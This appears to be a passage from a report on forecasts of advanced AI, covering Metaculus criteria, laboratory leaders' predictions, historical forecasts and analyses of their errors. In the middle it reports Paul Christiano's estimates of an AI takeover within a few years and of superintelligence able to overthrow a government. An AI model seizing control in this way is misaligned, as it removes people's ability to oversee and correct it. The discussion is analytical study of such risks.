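Metaculus lets anyone submit a forecast and updates the combined result as people revise theirs. On 26 July 2026, its median forecast was August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first "general" AI. About 1,800 people had answered the first question and 1,900 the second. Both medians predate METR's assessment.

The four years between the medians come from the resolution criteria, which are the conditions that settle a question. For weakly general AI, a single system has to:

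- pass a typed conversation test against human judges;
- resolve ambiguous pronouns that require common sense;
- do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam;
- learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

To count as general AI, a single system must answer expert questions in many subjects, solve programming problems, assemble a model car using a robot, and pass a two-hour conversation test with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine.

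None of these tests involves strategic judgement. A system could pass all of them and still be a poor chief executive, or surpass every military commander at strategy and fail because its robot could not assemble the car. A question can also stay open after the necessary abilities exist, because somebody has to run the tests on one system. The general-AI question sets a lower standard than TED-AI in most respects, because answering experts' questions is easier than outperforming experts at their work, but unlike TED-AI it requires a robot.

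The forecasts also assume different conditions. Metaculus forecasters predict when something will happen in the actual world, so they should allow for wars, laws and voluntary pauses, whereas the AI Futures Project now leaves out deliberate slowdowns. In December 2025 the project cited a combined forecast from Metaculus and the betting site Manifold that gave a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2030, but such an average mixes several definitions of AGI and does not correspond to any single event.

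### What people at the laboratories expect

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. By the end of that year, the AI Futures Project described 2027 and 2028 as typical dates in the most optimistic statements from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Most such statements are personal forecasts, and official company positions are usually narrower. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express reports that it is "making strong progress" towards this. That is a target for one product, and a company can set a target without thinking it will probably meet it. An automated researcher is also closer to an SAR than to TED-AI. On Alphabet's earnings call of 28 October 2026, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that AI was already speeding up Google's training and releases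 and that he expected more acceleration over the next twelve months. Two weeks earlier, the company's co-founder Sergey Brin had spoken of "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", meaning recursive self-improvement. *2027*, by The Random Archivist, quotes both men. Neither remark includes a date for machines that surpass people.

Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, said in an interview reported by People Matters that he expected "broadly superhuman AI" in about 1.3 years, or around the end of 2027. He meant AI that matches or beats the best human experts in technical, creative and professional fields, a definition close to that of TED-AI. He said this was his own view, not Anthropic's.

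Paul Christiano's statements in November drew the most attention. He helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots, was until recently head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, and has sat on the board of the OpenAI Foundation since September. He was speaking only for himself. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and meaningful risk within six to twelve months. He thought the chance of a takeover would be about 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

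These probabilities of losing control are not directly comparable with a date for superhuman AI, because a takeover requires AI that is both powerful enough and hostile or indifferent to what people want. Christiano gave something closer to a capability forecast on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he gave a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slowed down. In an earlier interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel had summarised Christiano's timelines as 15 per cent by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040.

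Christiano argues partly by analogy with mathematics. In October AI produced a surge of mathematical results that he considered greater than the previous decade's progress, and he asked what would happen if the same thing occurred in machine learning. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he conceded two differences: machine learning is messier and depends more on scarce compute. Both differences are serious, since a mathematician can check a proof without running an experiment, while an AI researcher may have to train a model for weeks to test an idea. Christiano replied that companies are putting far more money and attention into automating AI research than they put into mathematics. He also told his audience that no quantitative model or comparable past case supported his numbers, and that any figure was a subjective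 opinion.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, introduced the lectures. He had been warning that machines might become smarter than humans within ten years. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) quotes him as saying that he now hears Christiano talk of 18 months. Hinton was reporting Christiano's forecast without adopting it, so his remark is not independent support for it.

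### What people stand to gain

When AI companies are raising money, they gain from forecasting early dates, because investors will pay more for a company that they think is about to automate its own research. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, which was two weeks after METR's assessment appeared. But a company that says it is about to automate its research also invites regulation, and in Anthropic's case the claim triggers stricter safeguards under its own policy. Anthropic's public report in August understated the acceleration, so companies do not always exaggerate.

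Members of the AI Futures Project want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and an early date makes the case for a pause more urgent. They also published a famous scenario with 2027 in its title. In 2025 they nevertheless moved their forecasts to later dates, which embarrassed them and weakened their argument. Lin wants companies to cut the pace of research to about a quarter of its present speed, a position that does little to promote his employer.

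People who dismiss early dates have interests too. As head of Nvidia, which sells chips to AI companies, Jensen Huang opposed a slowdown and called Hinton's 10 per cent estimate of the risk of extinction "not grounded on science". A slowdown would have reduced Nvidia's sales. Metaculus forecasters have little money at stake either way, but they will wait years to learn whether they were right about 2032, so they have less reason to work hard on that question than on one that closes next month.

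These motives can bias forecasts in different directions, but they do not make a forecast false. They matter most where outsiders cannot check the evidence, as with the redacted parts of METR's assessment.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil compared

On 27 November Patel released a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, whose research on the returns to software effort appeared earlier. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, so their forecasts seem to be 13 years apart.

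Much of that gap comes from comparing different events. Full automation presumably includes physical work, which needs many robots as well as intelligence. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil and Kokotajlo both estimated the probability of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave about 20 per cent and Kokotajlo more than 50. They agreed that this was not a huge difference and that either probability was high enough to require a serious plan.

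Part of the remaining difference could arise because one forecast is conditional and the other is not. Kokotajlo's 60 per cent might apply only if nobody slows development. If he also sees a 40 per cent chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out such AI before 2029, his unconditional probability is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent. If Erdil's 20 per cent already includes the possibility of a slowdown, their forecasts would differ by 16 points instead of 40.

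A slowdown is a real possibility. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a voluntary slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Huang and President Trump did not. The November forecast applies only if there is no slowdown, so if the companies do slow down and 2028 arrives without an SAR, nobody could tell whether the forecast was right.

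## How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have predicted dates for human-level machines since the 1950s. Many of those dates have passed without such a machine, though a few dates from twentieth-century forecasts are still in the future. Forecasts of computing power were more accurate. Some recent forecasts of AI performance on particular tests underestimated the speed of progress.

### The first AI researchers

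Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced the best-known early forecasts to their original wording.

| Forecaster | What machines would do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1957 | "be the world's chess champion" | by 1967 |
| Simon, 1960 | be capable of "doing any work that a man can do" | by 1980 |
| Good, 1959 | serve as "a really useful artificial brain" | 1972 to 1989 |
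| Good, 1962 | reach the level of "the baby Newton and better" | 1978 |
| Good, 1965 | "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man" | more probable than not by 2000 |
| Good, 1970 | the same as in 1965 | 1984 to 2004 |
| Marvin Minsky, 1961 | "surpass us in general intelligence" | possibly "within our lifetime" |
| Minsky, 1967 | leave "few compartments of intellect" outside their realm | "within a generation" |

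Simon's chess forecast came true thirty years late, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. He made his forecast about work in 1960, in an essay on whether machines would manage corporations, though writers often date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book. The forecast about work had clearly failed by 1980. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs. But comparative advantage depends on relative productivity, so people could still have work even if machines could do every job, just as a lawyer may hire a secretary who types more slowly than she does. The jobs Simon expected people to keep included some "nonprogrammed problem solving", which means making decisions without a set procedure and covers most strategic decisions.

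Good's forecasts are harder to score. If "more probable than not" meant 60 per cent, he allowed a 40 per cent chance of being wrong, so one miss is weak evidence about his judgement. His ranges count against him more, since the 1959 range ended in 1989 and the 1970 range in 2004. The wait he expected also grew, from 16 years in 1962 to 24 years in 1970.

In 1961 Minsky forecast only that machines "may" surpass us, so the forecast could not fail. His 1967 forecast gave a deadline of one generation, and it failed unless a generation is much longer than thirty years. His most notorious prediction, a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years", comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, and he denied ever making it. The article has other serious errors, including calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and describing a robot that could barely manage straight corridors as nearly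 ready to explore the moon.

In 1960 the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider reported that a study group on Air Force research had estimated machines alone would not do much problem solving "of military significance" before 1980. Licklider expected people and computers to work closely together in the meantime, with people setting the goals, and thought this period might last 10 years or 500.

These pioneers were more optimistic than many of their colleagues. According to figures Muehlhauser reproduces, 27 per cent of the researchers Michie polled in 1972 expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent in more than 50. Only the last group could still be right. Most early AI papers gave no date, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to publish one.

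### Forecasts of computing power

After the early disappointments, few experts published dates. The search behind the best-known collection of AI forecasts found only three individual predictions made between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec. All three extrapolated computing power.

Moravec's hardware forecasts have held up well. In the late 1970s he expected a supercomputer to reach 10¹² operations a second, then his estimate for the brain, by about 2000. In 1997 Deep Blue's chips did the equivalent of three times as much, though only for chess. In the 1990s he raised his estimate to 10¹⁴ and expected $1,000 to buy that much before 2030. Kurzweil told Science Friday that $1,000 already buys about 1.35 × 10¹⁴. Moravec's earliest date, 1984, assumed an Apollo-scale effort that nobody undertook.

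Kurzweil overestimated how quickly computing power per dollar would grow. He projected that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by the end of 2022, about 74 times the figure he later gave. At the recent pace of doubling every 19 months, closing that gap would take nearly ten years.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, give a reason why hardware is easier to forecast. They distinguish "grind", which takes work and money, from insight, which takes new ideas. Progress by grind follows a fairly smooth curve because the efforts of many engineers average out, but insight is harder to predict, and mathematicians seldom try to say when someone will solve a famous problem. Anyone who derives the date of AI from the price of chips assumes that only grind remains. Moravec himself allowed about two more decades after the hardware arrived for machines to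 match people at everything, so that part of his forecast remains open until about 2048.

### Vinge's two dates

Vinge wrote in 1993 that the "creation of greater than human intelligence will occur during the next thirty years". That period ended in March 2023, and the forecast failed. In the essay's abstract, he predicted only that "the technological means" would exist by then, which is harder to judge. If someone builds a superhuman machine in 2029 using chips and methods that existed in 2023, Vinge's defenders could say that the means existed by his deadline.

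He also wrote that he would be surprised if the event came "before 2005 or after 2030". The lower bound has held, and it deserves some credit because both of Good's ranges put the machine before 2005. The upper bound can't be judged yet. A superhuman machine in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, would fall within the range, while one in 2042, the median date in AI Impacts' latest survey, would come 12 years too late.

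Vinge kept the same range, calling it "reasonable" in his 2003 notes and repeating it in 2010. One remark in the 1993 essay suggests that he privately expected the event earlier. He wrote that he would have been more comfortable seeing it from a thousand years away "instead of twenty". That points to about 2013, though a passing remark is a poor basis for judging a forecast.

### Ninety-five predictions

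Armstrong and Sotala tested the common complaint that AI is always about twenty years away. They used a literature search that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had done for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The search found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. By that rule, Vinge's 2005 to 2030 would become 2017 and count as a failure, though his range has not expired.

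Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34 per cent) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39 per cent). They concluded that experts did no better than anyone else. A date in that range is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but too distant for anyone to prove the researcher wrong for most of a career. *AI timeline predictions*, a post on the same data, found that half of all predictions that put AI within 75 years put it 15 to 30 years ahead.

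The comparison with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether the forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority rather than on something else, such as a model or an argument. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) had already repeated the faulty result in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*.

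AI Impacts sorted the forecasters into four groups by field, and Armstrong calculated how far ahead each group had put AI, in figures that Grace published:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ a good deal, although each is small. AGI researchers' optimism may come from what they know, or people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it.

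Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but maintained that experts are poor at predicting when AI will arrive. Their predictions vary widely, and many have already failed. Psychologists also find that people develop good judgement mainly when they get prompt feedback, which people forecasting AI's arrival don't get. These are good reasons to distrust a confident date, but they don't show that experts know no more than other people.

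Another of the original arguments fails. Armstrong and Sotala found that 15 predictions known to be wrong looked much like the rest, and inferred that newer predictions probably had the same faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects that predictions with short timelines fail first. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, half of the failed predictions would be ten-year ones, although only a third of the predictions were. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter timelines on average than the whole set. If the failed predictions look like the rest, newer predictions must differ from older ones.

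A comparison by AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 gave similar waits for human-level AI. The six made before 1980 were more optimistic, all giving waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years. The probability of this happening by chance is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6 per cent.

A forecaster can honestly predict, year after year, that human-level AI is thirty years away. Suppose someone thinks that each year brings a 2.3 per cent chance of human-level AI if it has not arrived yet. The chance that it has still not arrived after t years is 0.977^t, which falls to one half after about 30 years. If a year passes without it, the same calculation applies and the median is still 30 years away. This forecaster is consistent, but has learned nothing from the year's AI research that would change the odds.

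The collection is also a poor sample of opinion. According to *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts removed duplicates and other unsuitable entries and added a few it knew of, which left 65 predictions. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of these came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists, or one series of interviews. People who volunteer a prediction also seem to choose dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answer surveys.

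### Predicting AI within one's own lifetime

Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, proposed in 2007 that people tend to predict that exciting technologies will arrive in the last years they can expect to be alive to enjoy them. He called this the Maes–Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Maes had collected public predictions that people would copy their minds into computers, and compared the dates with the forecasters' seventieth birthdays. Her colleague Rodney Brooks recalled that the years matched for every forecaster, but according to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, nobody kept the data.

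Later tests on human-level AI did not confirm the law. Armstrong and Sotala estimated the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions and found that 12, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the predictions were spread evenly over the fifty years around that date, about 20 per cent would fall in that range.

The law also implies that older people should predict shorter waits. If everyone expected to live to 80 and followed the law exactly, a 30-year-old would predict AI in 50 years and a 70-year-old in 10. The correlation between age and predicted wait would then be −1. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017, which is practically none.

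People might still follow the Maes-Garreau law when they predict the singularity, placing it within their own lifetimes, because a superintelligence or a copy of their mind might save them from death. A machine that only matched human workers probably would not. Kelly did a small search for singularity predictions and found only that many people expected it within their lifetimes, which for a young forecaster includes almost any date in the next fifty years.

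### Forecasts that were too slow

Anyone who had simply learned to discount optimistic forecasts would have been badly wrong about some recent milestones. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a professional when people thought this was at least a decade away. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares other results with the dates AI researchers gave in the 2016 survey:

| Milestone | Forecast | Reached |
|---|---|---|
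| Write Python code for algorithms such as quicksort | 2026 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2022 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2022 |
| Beat the best human players of the video game *Angry Birds* | 2020 | not when the article appeared |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | mid-2021 | not when the article appeared |

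The researchers' predicted dates were too late for programming and open-ended questions and too early for laundry and *Angry Birds*. No single correction, such as adding ten years to every date, would have improved all these forecasts. A milestone can also remain unmet because few people work on it, although nobody has shown that this happened with *Angry Birds*.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites an analysis of 64 AI questions from July 2021, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that Metaculus forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. In 2022 and 2023, language models improved faster than most experts had expected, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. In May 2026, a new model's time horizon was already within the range that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had predicted for the end of the year.

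### How AI 2027 graded itself

Lifland and Kokotajlo later graded the predictions that *AI 2027* had made for 2025 and estimated that progress had run at about 75 per cent of the scenario's pace. The scenario put nearly full automation of coding about 23 months after its publication. At 75 per cent of the pace, it would take about 31 months and arrive around November 2027. Superintelligence would move from early 2028 to early 2029.

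By this estimate, the scenario predicted progress that was too fast, but it was much closer than a forecast of little change would have been. The result also depends on what the graders measure. In November, the project estimated that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario, although four months earlier overall progress had seemed to be behind it.

Outsiders should check such grades because forecasters may be generous to themselves, although Lifland and Kokotajlo did publish an unflattering figure. When Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess the predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the predictions did surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's own assessment proved very inaccurate.

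### What past failures can show

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found it difficult to learn much from old long-range forecasts, partly because many are too vague to score. Forecasts of human-level AI are also hard to learn from because, until somebody builds such a machine, every forecast whose date has passed must have failed, however good the forecaster was. Since these forecasts all failed for the same reason, fifteen failures are not fifteen independent tests.

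A failed forecast should still reduce trust in the method behind it. Suppose a method is equally likely to be good or bad, and that a good method gives the right date 80 per cent of the time and a bad one 10 per cent. Before any test, its next forecast has a 45 per cent chance of being right. After one failure, the chance that the method is good falls to 18 per cent, and the chance that its next forecast is right falls to 23 per cent. Trust in another forecaster should fall only to the extent that the two use the same method.

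Many early researchers thought a machine that mastered chess would have mastered the core of human thought. Deep Blue refuted that idea because it won at chess but could do nothing else. Today's forecasters rely mainly on trends in measured performance and on signs that AI is speeding up its own development, neither of which Simon had. His failed forecast is therefore weak evidence about whether AI will automate programming in 2027.

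Earlier forecasting mistakes are relevant to a forecast that infers strategic judgement from success at programming. A 1982 article in *Fortune*, which Muehlhauser quotes, called a similar mistake the "first-step fallacy": people who got a simple program to work assumed they were already on the way to a truly intelligent one. Programming covers far more than chess did, and the same language models that write code can also forecast elections and persuade donors, so the inference is safer now than in 1960. But it still uses success at tasks with quick, clear results to predict success at decisions without them.

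Hubert Dreyfus, an early sceptic, argued in 1965 that the methods AI researchers were using would not lead to human-level intelligence. Muehlhauser thinks he was largely right, for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong and colleagues point out that, by any reasonable standard, the founders of AI should have been better forecasters than a philosopher from outside the field. But Dreyfus's arguments were mostly about programs that follow rules written by people. Modern systems learn from data, so his success is weak evidence against forecasts based on what those systems do.
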